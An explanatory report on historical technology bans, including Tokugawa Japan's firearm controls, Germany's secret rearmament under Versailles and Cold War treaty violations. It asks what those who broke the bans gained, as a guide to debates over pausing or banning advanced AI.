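# Historical technology bans and the advantage gained by those who broke them

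## What counts as a ban, as breaking it, and as an advantage?

A technology ban is a law, treaty or agreement that forbids making, holding or using a technology. Rulers and governments have issued such bans for centuries, mostly against weapons such as firearms, poison gas, oversized battleships, germ weapons and nuclear bombs. Since the 1970s, scientists have also paused some of their own research, and many governments have outlawed human cloning. Usually, some party has cheated, withdrawn or never joined. What those parties gained is an old question in arms control that now also matters for AI. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders urged the US Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

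Opponents of such proposals reply that a ban binds only those who obey it, and so gives an advantage to those who don't. The American Enterprise Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) cites a Cold War example, in which the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues more broadly that "nations that restrict inquiry fall behind". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think mutual restraint is implausible because armed forces want the same capabilities that make a system hazardous, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute a game-theory version of the argument, which holds that two states might both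 prefer a joint halt, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does.

Others think restraint is more common and more robust than this. *Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists dozens of technologies that states delayed, dropped or never built. States began or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Maas concludes that the record is imperfect but better than states' rational interests would predict, though he doubts that AI shares many of the features that helped restraint succeed.

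To some extent the two sides address different questions. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, but we can't tell from that alone what it could then do that it couldn't do before. And several of Maas's cases involve no ban.

### Bans, pauses and limits

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts restraints by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some keep the underlying technology from spreading to more states, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Bans in the strict sense, such as the one on land mines, leave the technology available to everyone but forbid states to build or stockpile the weapon. Quantity limits, such as those the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 placed on battleships, permit the weapon but cap how much of it each side may have. Other rules cover only use. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a state could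 stockpile gas shells and would break the rule only by firing them.

The type of rule affects how large a head start a state can gain by breaking it. A state that exceeds a quantity limit gets more of something its rivals already have and know how to make. A state that breaks a rule on use may face enemies who already stock the same weapon and can retaliate within days or weeks. Breaking an outright ban on making or holding a weapon could give a larger head start, since rivals who kept the ban may have to start from nothing.

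A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that lasts for a set time or until some condition is met. Whether someone has broken it depends on its terms. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a single AI company stops training stronger models and resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause too. A company that resumed for that reason would not have broken its pause.

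### Four kinds of defector

A defector, in the sense that game theorists give the word, is a party that does not keep the restraint others keep. (It does not mean a person who flees a country.) Four kinds turn up in the historical cases:

- A secret cheat accepts the rule and breaks it out of sight. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and ran a large germ-weapons programme anyway.
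- An open withdrawer announces that it is leaving. North Korea did so with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.
- A loophole user keeps to the wording. The Hague declaration of 1899 outlawed projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas; in 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders.
- An outsider never accepts the rule. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a device in 1974.

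A state can fall into several of these categories in turn. North Korea, for example, cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty before withdrawing from it. The distinctions still matter because inspection helps with only some categories. Inspectors can look for secret violations, but a state outside a treaty doesn't have to let them in, and one using a loophole may willingly show them what it is doing.

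### Decisive, temporary or no advantage

A defector gains an advantage if breaking the ban lets it do something it could not have done otherwise, though quite often it doesn't. The advantage is decisive if it settles a war, a rivalry or a market before others can respond, and temporary if others cancel it by copying, defending or retaliating.

Several breaches of this last sort involved the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* reviews six Soviet violations that the US government listed in 1993. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in a way the treaty did not allow, after notifying the Americans of each transit. Two SS-12 missiles had stayed at a base they should have left, and some SS-20s had stood temporarily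 just outside the sites where crews were due to destroy them. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributes most of these violations to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

The argument that everyone must race depends heavily on whether the advantage would be decisive or temporary. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The winner's advantage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it gains at the loser's expense. If the winner takes everything (an advantage of 1), and the states are evenly matched and fairly sure what it takes to build the system, joining a rival's pause is worthwhile only when the harm from losing control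 would exceed about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. With an advantage of 0.7, that threshold falls to about 0.8. The inputs are assumptions, but it is plausible that states need less fear of losing control to keep to a pause when a defector has less to gain.

A country can also hold a long lead and still not finish first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a country that secretly keeps developing AI through a 36-month pause while the leading country waits. The cheating country passes the leader's frozen position after 12 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach the end point, AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, at month 39.6. The cheating country gains nothing if all that counts is who finishes first, but its two years in front could be decisive if it can use its system during that time to do something irreversible.

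### Nitze's standard and the timing test

During Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification in terms that American officials continued to use. As Hafemeister quotes him, the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This is less demanding than catching every breach. According to the foreword to Krass's 1985 book on verification, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, total certainty is unobtainable, and the question is what scale of evasion would matter militarily. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and tightened it by adding that inspectors should also be able to spot patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

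We can turn Nitze's definition into a timing test: a cheat gains only if it reaches a usable capability before others detect it and respond. Counting from the start of the forbidden work, let T be the month in which the cheat reaches that capability, D the month in which others detect it, and R the number of months they then need to respond. Their response takes effect in month D + R, so the cheat's lead is D + R − T months, or zero if that number is negative.

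| Situation | Usable weapon (T) | Detection (D) | Response time (R) | Response takes effect | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | month 36 | month 12 | 18 months | month 30 | none |
| Late detection | month 36 | month 30 | 18 months | month 48 | 12 months |
| Late detection, prepared rivals | month 36 | month 30 | 6 months | month 36 | none |

If the cheat's project takes 36 months and the rivals' response takes 18, the break-even point for detection is month 18. Each month of delay after that adds a month to the cheat's lead. The bottom row of the table shows that rivals who keep a laboratory, a stock of protective equipment or a half-finished design in reserve can detect the cheat much later without falling behind.

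Secrecy is not essential either. Much technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military purposes, so a state may spend 30 months on permitted civilian work that also completes most of the steps towards a bomb. If it then renounces the treaty with six months of work left, while the others still need 18, it has a 12-month lead without having hidden anything. Arms controllers call this rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability a breakout. Gan applies the same comparison to AI, where growing computing power keeps shortening the time a breakout takes. In his example, it falls from 12 months to under six over a two-year pause.

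The arithmetic assumes that somebody responds. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He distinguished between the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, and military measures, which might only restore the position that would have existed without an agreement or might go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still regarded "after detection—what?" as the fundamental question about compliance. If the injured parties only protest, R has no upper limit, and early detection is worth very little.

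A ban can also lengthen R when governments trust it. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) pointed out that a government which wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to develop other tools against it, and that being unable to detect breaches may tempt others to cheat.

People who agree on the facts of a violation can disagree completely about whether it was "militarily significant". The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in clear violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Hafemeister calls the radar insignificant because it would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* holds that Soviet violations often were militarily significant, and gives missile-tracking radar and the SS-25 missile as the most serious examples. On the timing test, Hafemeister has the stronger case about Krasnoyarsk,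 because the Soviet Union never brought the radar into service. The SS-25 is harder to dismiss because it was a working missile that the Soviet Union deployed.

### Three traps in reading the record

Any list of cases leaves out undetected cheating, and the history of the INF Treaty shows how easily a case can be missed. Before the treaty came into force, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty abolished, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of which was a party. Hafemeister writes that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles. Washington learned of the SS-23s in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own. If East Germany had said nothing, the transfers might have remained unknown.

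The record also includes accusations of cheating that were probably false. In 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" breach of the limit on underground nuclear tests, after the responsible American agencies had split three against three. The charge depended on estimates of explosion size from seismic waves, which made too little allowance for the different geology of the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites. After measurements at Semipalatinsk in 1988, the first President Bush withdrew the charge. The record also understates restraint because, as Maas observes, people remember new weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. The record is therefore biased in both directions, and correcting only for undetected cheating would make it too pessimistic about bans.

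The second trap is counting bans on things that nobody much wanted. A 1971 treaty keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, but the superpowers had shown little sign of wanting to put them there, so its clean record is poor evidence that states will give up something valuable. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans concern weapons that are not very effective, though they think it too simple to conclude that a useful weapon can never be banned. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, collecting cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Much of Maas's list would fail that test. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because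 they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. But Maas also fairly warns that once a state has rejected a technology, it is tempting to conclude that the technology would never have worked.

The last problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the ban. Suppose a cheat takes 36 months to build a weapon in secret that would have taken 24 in the open, and finishes 12 months ahead of rivals who kept their word. It has gained an advantage over those rivals. Without the ban it would have had the weapon a year sooner, but its rivals would have been working on one too, and it might have had no lead. Both comparisons are legitimate, and people who argue about bans tend to pick the one that suits them. Motives are just as hard to establish, because cost, infighting and diplomatic bargaining can all lead to restraint that later looks principled. Maas counts among his cases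 a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1868. Japan was at peace for most of that time, and a country without wars may buy few guns whether or not the law forbids them.

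## Did Tokugawa Japan give up guns, and what did the restrictions cost it?

The belief that Japan once banned guns comes mostly from one short book. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms after 1637 and lived almost entirely without them for more than two centuries. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarised the story for the college's alumni. Portuguese sailors brought two guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and by 1575 a single army could put 10,000 gunners into a battle. But a peasant could quickly learn to shoot well enough to kill a samurai, a hereditary warrior who had trained with the sword all his life. The samurai hated this, and their rulers made gunmaking a state monopoly and permitted only a tiny output.

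Perrin concluded that people can control technology and need not use something just because it has been invented. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that this fascinated readers who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The blogger lupusyonderboy makes the comparison directly in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, arguing that Japan had shut itself off so thoroughly that disarming its warring houses was "almost analogous" to disarming the world's powers. As early as 1979, Watt doubted that a closed feudal country at peace could prove so much. The story still spread, and both sides of the American gun debate used it. Advocates of gun control cited it as a success, while David Kopel, a gun-rights campaigner, replied that it had required a dictatorship.

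### Guns in the villages

Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's account. Enomoto, of Meiji University, sets out their findings, beginning with the "sword hunt" of 1588. In the first article of the order, Hideyoshi Toyotomi, the warlord then unifying the country, told peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other weapons. The second article mentioned only swords and short swords, and officials mainly collected those. One list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. Other orders of the time expressly let peasants keep firearms to shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Enomoto argues that Hideyoshi wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else by the right to wear two swords.

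Under the shogunate, the government that the Tokugawa shoguns later set up at Edo (now Tokyo), some 250 lords ran their own domains. Several of them counted their peasants' guns, and the totals make it hard to believe that the country was almost gun-free. The lord of Kumamoto found 1,630 guns in the main parts of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two homes. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the samurai had 200.

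The Matsumoto count slightly supports Perrin, because officials confiscated about 500 of those guns. The shogunate of the 1680s was trying to reduce the number of weapons in the countryside, but not to eliminate them.

Perrin dated Japan's abandonment of guns from the uprising of 1637–38, when an estimated 14,000 peasants in the south-west rose against their lords. The rebels made a last stand at Hara Castle, and Keith (2008), in *Early Modern Japanese Firepower*, finds that they relied heavily on the arquebus, an early shoulder gun. A government army of perhaps 120,000 men, with cannon, struggled to beat them. Enomoto thinks one reason may be that peasants who hunted every day were good shots. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu took 324 firearms from the few surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then replaced him, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. A government trying to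 abolish firearms would probably not have allowed that.

The shogunate did strictly forbid shooting people. In 1610 it threatened to kill every inhabitant of any village that used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water. Villages handled the day-to-day control of guns. A peasant's gun nominally belonged to the lord, whose officials kept a register, but the village decided who could use it. Enomoto describes one man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His neighbours judged him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted more. Villagers also sealed unused guns and told the domain when they wanted to repair or replace one. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an unwritten understanding not to fire on each other. Protesters who brought guns to a demonstration used them for signalling.

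The "250-year firearms ban" in Maas's list of technologies that states gave up was mainly a licensing system with a strict rule on the use of guns. It controlled guns fairly well until the nineteenth century, when landless outlaws began to acquire them illegally.

### Did the shogunate stop gunmaking on purpose?

Perrin's defenders have a better case about making and improving guns than about owning them. Lupusyonderboy quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and innovation, and that peace had not made guns irrelevant. In 1607 the shogunate ordered gunmakers to move to Nagahama and clear every order with Edo. The Commissioner of Guns approved almost nothing except the shogun's own purchases, and the shogun paid the gunsmiths a salary whether they worked or not. By 1673 the government had a standing order for 53 large guns one year and 334 small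 ones the next. Astroth adds that once the lords could get no guns at home or abroad, the shogunate didn't need to make many itself.

Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan, took the opposite view in his review of Perrin's book: "Guns went out of style because war ended." Peter Lorge, another critic, also thinks peace made guns irrelevant.

The timing gives Astroth some support. The last big siege of the civil wars ended in 1615, yet the gunsmiths of Sakai, near Osaka, still made 3,883 guns in 1653. If peace alone had ended demand, gunmaking should have collapsed soon after 1615. Sakai's output fell steeply after the shogunate tightened its rules on village guns in 1657, and again after it extended them to the whole country in the 1680s. Many of the lost customers were probably farmers, who still needed guns to shoot boar.

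But at least one lord evaded the monopoly. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, published by Japan's ministry for transport and tourism (MLIT), the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to learn the trade in Kunitomo, a gunmaking village beside Nagahama. He then set up a secret gun works that ran until the nineteenth century. Sakai's gun trade also survived. In a selection of documents from the city's Inoue Sekiemon gunsmith family, Yabuta (2024) describes an archive of more than 20,000 items, including a gun record from 1752.

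Sendai is the closest case here to a domain secretly breaking the restrictions, and it is hard to say what it gained. It had more guns than the shogunate intended. But the domains did not fight one another for more than two centuries, and by the time they did, Sendai's matchlocks (guns fired with a burning cord) were obsolete.

The best-known evidence that the restrictions held back innovation is weaker than it looks. European armies replaced the matchlock with the flintlock, which makes its own spark, and Japan did not. Perrin says that the shogun was not interested when Dutch traders brought him some. But Romanchev (2024), in *Guns for the Samurai*, notes that Japanese gunners had a practical objection: the blow of the flint disturbed their aim, and the gun often misfired. Aim mattered more in Japan than in Europe. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, explains in a lecture on the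 period that Western armies fired in massed volleys, whereas Japanese gunnery valued the individual marksman.

A clearer case of suppression came late in the Tokugawa period. Takashima Shūhan, an official in Nagasaki, learned Western gunnery from the Dutch, bought muskets and cannon through their trading post, and by 1840 had trained about 300 men. In 1841 he gave a demonstration near Edo that impressed officials, and the shogunate bought the weapons. A year later it convicted him of exceeding his authority and locked him up for four years. After American warships arrived in 1853, it pardoned him and made him its chief military instructor. The shogunate had lost about a decade in which it could have been training an army, which seems a more definite loss than any in the previous two hundred years.

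### Why the standstill was cheap until 1853

A halt to weapons development is dangerous if a rival carries on. The shogunate had controlled its rivals inside Japan by making lords spend long periods in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The expense of travelling with a large retinue also kept the lords short of money for war. Abroad, Japan had withdrawn from Korea in the 1590s, expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and confined its remaining European trade to a few Dutchmen at Nagasaki. No foreign power tried to invade for two centuries. Europeans had better weapons but little reason to send an army so far.

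Japan was also lucky to miss few important improvements in firearms, at least on land. Romanchev observes that infantry firearms changed only slightly between the sixteenth century and the early nineteenth. The flintlock muskets Europeans used against Napoleon were still slow to load and inaccurate beyond short range.

Firearms then began to improve faster. Gunmakers had long known that spiral grooves inside a barrel, called rifling, spin a bullet and keep it straight, but soldiers had to hammer a tight-fitting bullet down the grooves, which took too long in battle. The Minié bullet of 1848 was narrow enough to slide in easily, and its hollow base expanded on firing to grip the grooves. In a test reported by Hoya, 20 men each fired ten shots at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. At 100 yards, smoothbore muskets scored 149 hits out of 200 and Minié rifles scored 189. At 400 yards,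 the muskets scored 9 and the rifles 105.

In July 1853, before many armies had adopted the new rifles, Commodore Matthew Perry brought an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned in 1854 and got a treaty, and Britain, Russia, the Netherlands and France soon got theirs. If anyone exploited Japan's standstill, it was these countries, which had never been subject to the shogunate's rules. They gained access to ports and terms of trade that Japan would otherwise have refused.

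Japan lacked steam warships and heavy artillery in 1853, though, and gun control was not to blame for this. The shogunate's limits on shipbuilding mattered more than its limits on muskets, and it seems to have understood this. Sakamoto Takuya, in a study of how the Asano lords of Hiroshima rearmed, notes that the shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships within three months of Perry's arrival. More wars at home would not necessarily have saved Japan either. China had fought repeatedly in the eighteenth century, and Britain still defeated it in 1839–42. Neither country had industrialised, and a different policy on matchlocks could not have made up for that.

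### How Chōshū got round the embargo

The treaties of 1858 reserved arms purchases for the shogunate. Romanchev reports that the shogunate relaxed this rule in 1859 to allow buying at the open ports, then tried to regain control in the summer of 1863, when it began to fight radicals who wanted to expel all foreigners.

Chōshū, a large domain at the western end of Japan's main island, was the radicals' stronghold. It fired on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait in 1863, and in 1864 its troops attacked the imperial palace in Kyoto, after which the shogunate treated it as an outlaw. This put Chōshū under an effective arms embargo, since it had no authority to buy weapons and foreigners could not legally trade at its harbour at Shimonoseki.

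This did not last, because the profits were too large. In 1865 Portman, the American chargé d'affaires, warned Washington of a tendency to aid Chōshū "in view of large profits to be realized". He urged his government to deliver the ships that Americans had built for the shogunate. Later that year Chōshū bought guns through Satsuma, a powerful domain in the far south that had fought against it in Kyoto the year before. Sakamoto Ryōma, a samurai who was trying to reconcile the two domains, acted as go-between. According to Romanchev, Chōshū obtained 4,300 Minié rifles this way, most likely British Enfields, and about 3,000 older smoothbore muskets.

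Satsuma's own purchases were more open. It obtained permission in the autumn of 1866 to buy 10,000 rifles, and ended up with 6,598. Hoya lists the transactions at Nagasaki, in lots of 20 to 680 guns, from more than ten foreign firms. Most Enfields cost between 9 and 15 ryō, when one ryō was nominally the price of a year's rice for one person. A hundred Sniders, which loaded at the breech (the rear of the barrel) and so fired about three times as fast, cost 26½ ryō each. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) describes Western merchants supplying several sides at once, a much broader market than in popular histories, which tend to credit a single Scot, Thomas Glover. With so many sellers competing, an embargo on one domain had little chance of working.

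Romanchev's port statistics, added up by year, show how fast the trade grew. The figure for 1866 is partly an estimate because fire destroyed the Yokohama account books.

| Year | Small arms imported through Nagasaki, Yokohama and Kobe–Osaka |
|---|---|
| 1863 | 5,817 |
| 1864 | 11,568 |
| 1865 | 82,693 |
| 1866 | about 74,600 |
| 1867 | 167,700 |
| 1868 | 156,835 |
| 1869 | 107,776 |

The shogunate was suspicious of Chōshū. Two of the domain's officers, Katsura and Itō, told the British minister, Sir Harry Parkes, that the shogunate had sent an official to inquire into their people's dealings with foreigners. The American minister, Van Valkenburgh, forwarded a memorandum of this conversation to Washington in 1866 (*Mr. Van Valkenburgh to Mr. Seward*). The shogunate's difficulty was therefore Ikle's question of what to do after detection, rather than detection itself. It demanded that Chōshū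 give up land worth 100,000 koku of rice a year and that its rulers retire. When Chōshū refused, the shogunate invaded.

### How much did the rifles decide?

The shogunate's 1866 invasion of Chōshū went badly. Katsura and Itō said that Chōshū had beaten the shogun's forces at three points on its borders within four days in July, capturing about 40 guns with very light losses. They were not neutral witnesses, but the shogunate did abandon the campaign within months.

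Hoya quotes a better witness, a samurai from the Kaga domain who watched the fighting near Kokura. The Chōshū riflemen ran forward together, scattered to find cover when the drums stopped, and showed their faces only to shoot or crawl ahead. Fresh men kept replacing those in front, and nobody carried a spear. He also saw them loading their guns from the back, so the force had at least some breech-loaders as well as Miniés.

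In his account, the effects of weapons and training are hard to separate. Men scattered behind cover can't do much with a musket, because it misses almost everything at 300 yards. But a rifle is wasted on men trained to stand in a block and wait for the order to fire a volley. Chōshū had created its volunteer militia in 1863, which gave it time to practise.

Choshu also had a political advantage. Katsura claimed that the other lords gave the shogun only faint support because they thought he was behaving oppressively. Van Valkenburgh had concluded from an imperial order for the attack that the government was united. Katsura proved right when Satsuma refused to send troops. Because the coalition against it was half-hearted, Choshu needed far fewer embargoed rifles than it would have needed against the whole country.

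By the next war, in January 1868, Chōshū had largely lost its advantage in equipment. Romanchev estimates that the shogunate had around 75,000 modern small arms, compared with up to 60,000 for Satsuma, Chōshū and their closest allies. At Toba–Fushimi, outside Kyoto, the Tokugawa side had twice as many breech-loading guns as its opponents and still lost. According to Romanchev, Totman attributes this to Satsuma and Chōshū having their better rifles where and when they were needed.

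The shogunate had trouble turning purchases into fighting power. In 1862 it turned down some Swiss rifles because its men lacked the training to use them. It later ordered 40,000 Chassepots, the latest French breech-loader, but paid for and received no more than 3,000, and the needle-fired types saw little use because they were hard to maintain and ammunition was scarce. Even so, Hoya finds that between 1862 and 1867 the shogunate converted its troops to rifles and raised conscripts until they made up about half of its forces. These reforms went against everything samurai status rested on, and Chōshū had fewer vested interests in the way when it started. After Toba–Fushimi the imperial court declared the Tokugawa its enemies, and many lords who had been waiting to see who would win went over to the court. The last Tokugawa loyalists surrendered in 1869.

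Without rifles, Chōshū would quite possibly have lost in 1866, and there might have been no alliance left to win in 1868. But the advantage they gave was temporary by this report's definitions, because the shogunate matched it within about two years. About 70% of the guns in the table arrived in 1867 or later, when everyone was buying. The old Tokugawa restrictions don't explain the result, because in 1853 nearly all of Japan's firearms were matchlocks, perhaps 200,000 of them, of much the same design in every domain. Chōshū won because it changed its army faster than a government that had more money, more guns and far more to lose from the change.

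## What did Germany and Japan gain by breaking the arms limits of 1919 to 1936?

After the First World War, the victors limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany secretly broke these limits for more than a decade, then rejected them openly, and in June 1940 its army entered Paris. This case is the strongest evidence for the view that those who break arms limits win. Japan, the other well-known defector of the period, left the naval treaties to build a larger fleet, but had lost nearly all of that fleet by 1945.

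The historian Ian Johnson makes the strongest claim about Germany, arguing in *Sowing the Wind* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Hitler could not have launched his wars without weapons research that Germany had carried out secretly in the Soviet Union. In *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), Tanner considers it debatable how much the cheating of the 1920s affected German strength in the late 1930s. To judge between them, we need to distinguish what Germany gained by violating the limits secretly from what it gained by rearming openly later.

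### What Versailles forbade

The Allies presented the Treaty of Versailles to Germany in 1919 and gave it almost no chance to negotiate. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) lists the treaty's main terms. The army could have 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. The treaty abolished conscription and made officers serve for 25 years and other ranks for 12, so that the army could not give large numbers of young men short training. It also dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, and banned heavy artillery and poison gas. The navy could keep 15,000 sailors and six battleships. German troops had to stay out of the Rhineland, next to France and Belgium.

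Allied officers enforced these limits inside Germany. Article 205 of the treaty, as given in the U.S. State Department's annotated text, allowed them to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, at Germany's expense. By Tanner's count, about 400 officers carried out 33,381 inspections. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,000 aeroplanes.

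The inspectors had to work through a German liaison committee, whose first head was a Prussian general strongly opposed to the treaty. Koch and colleagues write that factories almost always had warning of "surprise" visits. Inspectors still found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns at one plant in Saxony. They paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of anything they helped to find. Inspection almost stopped in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, over unpaid reparations. After it resumed, the Allies made more than 2,000 visits in five months and concluded that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. The other 5% included a disguised General Staff and arms factories that had not been converted to civilian work.

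### Schools in Russia and submarines in Holland

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to develop banned weapons where no inspector could go. Soviet Russia was willing to host the work, partly because both countries wanted to get rid of Poland. Seeckt first hoped to move whole arms factories there, but most of these ventures failed. From the mid-1920s the two armies concentrated on shared schools and testing grounds.

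The air school was at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow. German pilots began training there in 1924, and the Soviet air force handed over the base a year later in return for instruction and a look at German designs. All but one of Germany's aircraft makers sent prototypes, according to *Partners in Arms* (Johnson, 2021). The tank school, near Kazan on the Volga, tested armoured vehicles that German firms had designed under the name "tractors". At two further sites, chemists experimented with poison gas, and the results persuaded German commanders that it did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning. Fewer than 1,000 Germans, most of them at Lipetsk, trained in the Soviet Union before Hitler closed the bases in 1933.

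In 1922 German shipyards set up a front company in the Netherlands, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, where German designers drew up submarines for sale to foreign navies. Finland, Spain and Turkey let Germans run the new boats' sea trials, which gave crews and shipbuilders practice. A small boat built in Finland became the model for Germany's first new type. By 1934, Koch and colleagues report, the parts of 12 submarines were at the Kiel naval base awaiting assembly. Some of this work used a loophole rather than breaking the rules, because the Treaty of Versailles did not explicitly stop German-owned firms from making arms abroad.

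At home, Seeckt turned the small army into a trained core around which a much larger force could form. He called it an army of leaders, and its soldiers learned to do the jobs of their superiors. The long terms of service, which the Allies had intended as a restriction, helped make it highly professional. The army also kept close ties with large paramilitary groups. Wilhelm Groener, a general and former defence minister, argued in 1933 that the Allies had driven young men into such groups, including the Nazis, by abolishing conscription.

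Two features of the treaty helped Germany to modernise. It set no limit on military spending, so money could go into research. And since the Allies had made Germany destroy its old tanks and guns, Seeckt could plan for new ones, while France and Britain still had huge stocks of ageing equipment.

### Caught in 1926 and left alone

The Allies knew about much of this early enough to act. In June 1925 they published a report in which inspectors accused Germany of hiding arms and giving young people military training, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian revealed the Russian connection. The owner of the Junkers aircraft company, which had lost a fortune on its factory near Moscow, had leaked the story to German politicians. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, then described the evasions at length in the German parliament.

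The German government fell, but nine days after the Guardian's story the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors, who left on 31 January 1927. TIME's *Momentous Transition* reported that Marshal Foch, the senior Allied commander, had given Germany "a clean bill of disarmament". In their last report, quoted by War on the Rocks, the inspectors found that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The Allies sent their final report to the League of Nations in July 1927. It was still in the League's archives six years later, when a member of parliament asked about its publication (Hansard, 13 November 1933). That month a Belgian senator got parts of it into print. *Germany's Obligations*, a news item in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, reported that they described hidden arms, militarised police and new fortifications.

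The Allies did nothing mainly because they disagreed about Germany. France wanted to keep it weak, while Britain wanted it stable and trading, thought the treaty too harsh, and worried about French power on the continent. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024), notes that in the early 1920s British planners had even prepared for a war against France, which they considered the "greatest menace to this country". France felt unable to act alone. The Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders, made the Allies even less willing to confront Germany over violations such as hidden gun barrels.

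Hitler came to power in January 1933 and expanded the secret work for two years. In March 1935 he announced conscription, an army of 36 divisions and an air force. Britain, France and Italy protested, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy, including submarines, up to 35% of the size of Britain's. The first new German submarine entered service 11 days later. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, and France would not move against them unless Britain did. Koch and colleagues write that historians agree a French or British attack would have succeeded quickly, because the German force was weak and Hitler was bluffing.

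In terms of the timing test set out earlier, detection came no later than December 1926, almost 13 years before the war, but the Allies did not respond.

### What secret work contributed to the victory of 1940

Germany built most of the army that beat France after it stopped hiding its rearmament. The Treaty of Versailles allowed ten divisions, Hitler announced 36 in 1935, and Germany mobilised over 100 in 1939. All the German tanks that fought in 1940 were built after the secret tank school at Kazan, in the Soviet Union, had closed, and none of the main test vehicles from Kazan went into mass production. The Messerschmitt 109 fighter and the Junkers 87 dive bomber both first flew in 1935, two years after the secret flying school at Lipetsk closed, and each prototype had a British Rolls-Royce engine. About one in seven of the tanks Germany used against France were Czech designs, which it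 acquired by taking over Czechoslovakia.

Secret work gave Germany skills and early design experience. Johnson counts more than 40 future generals who visited, studied, trained or taught in the Soviet Union. Very few German officers had handled tanks or aircraft by 1933, so those who had could teach the others. Designers had also made their early mistakes cheaply, on small numbers of prototypes. Submarines are the clearest case of time saved, since a navy starting from nothing in June 1935 would probably have needed two or three years to launch its first boats. But the military gain was small, because Germany had only 57 submarines in September 1939, and fewer than half could operate in the Atlantic.

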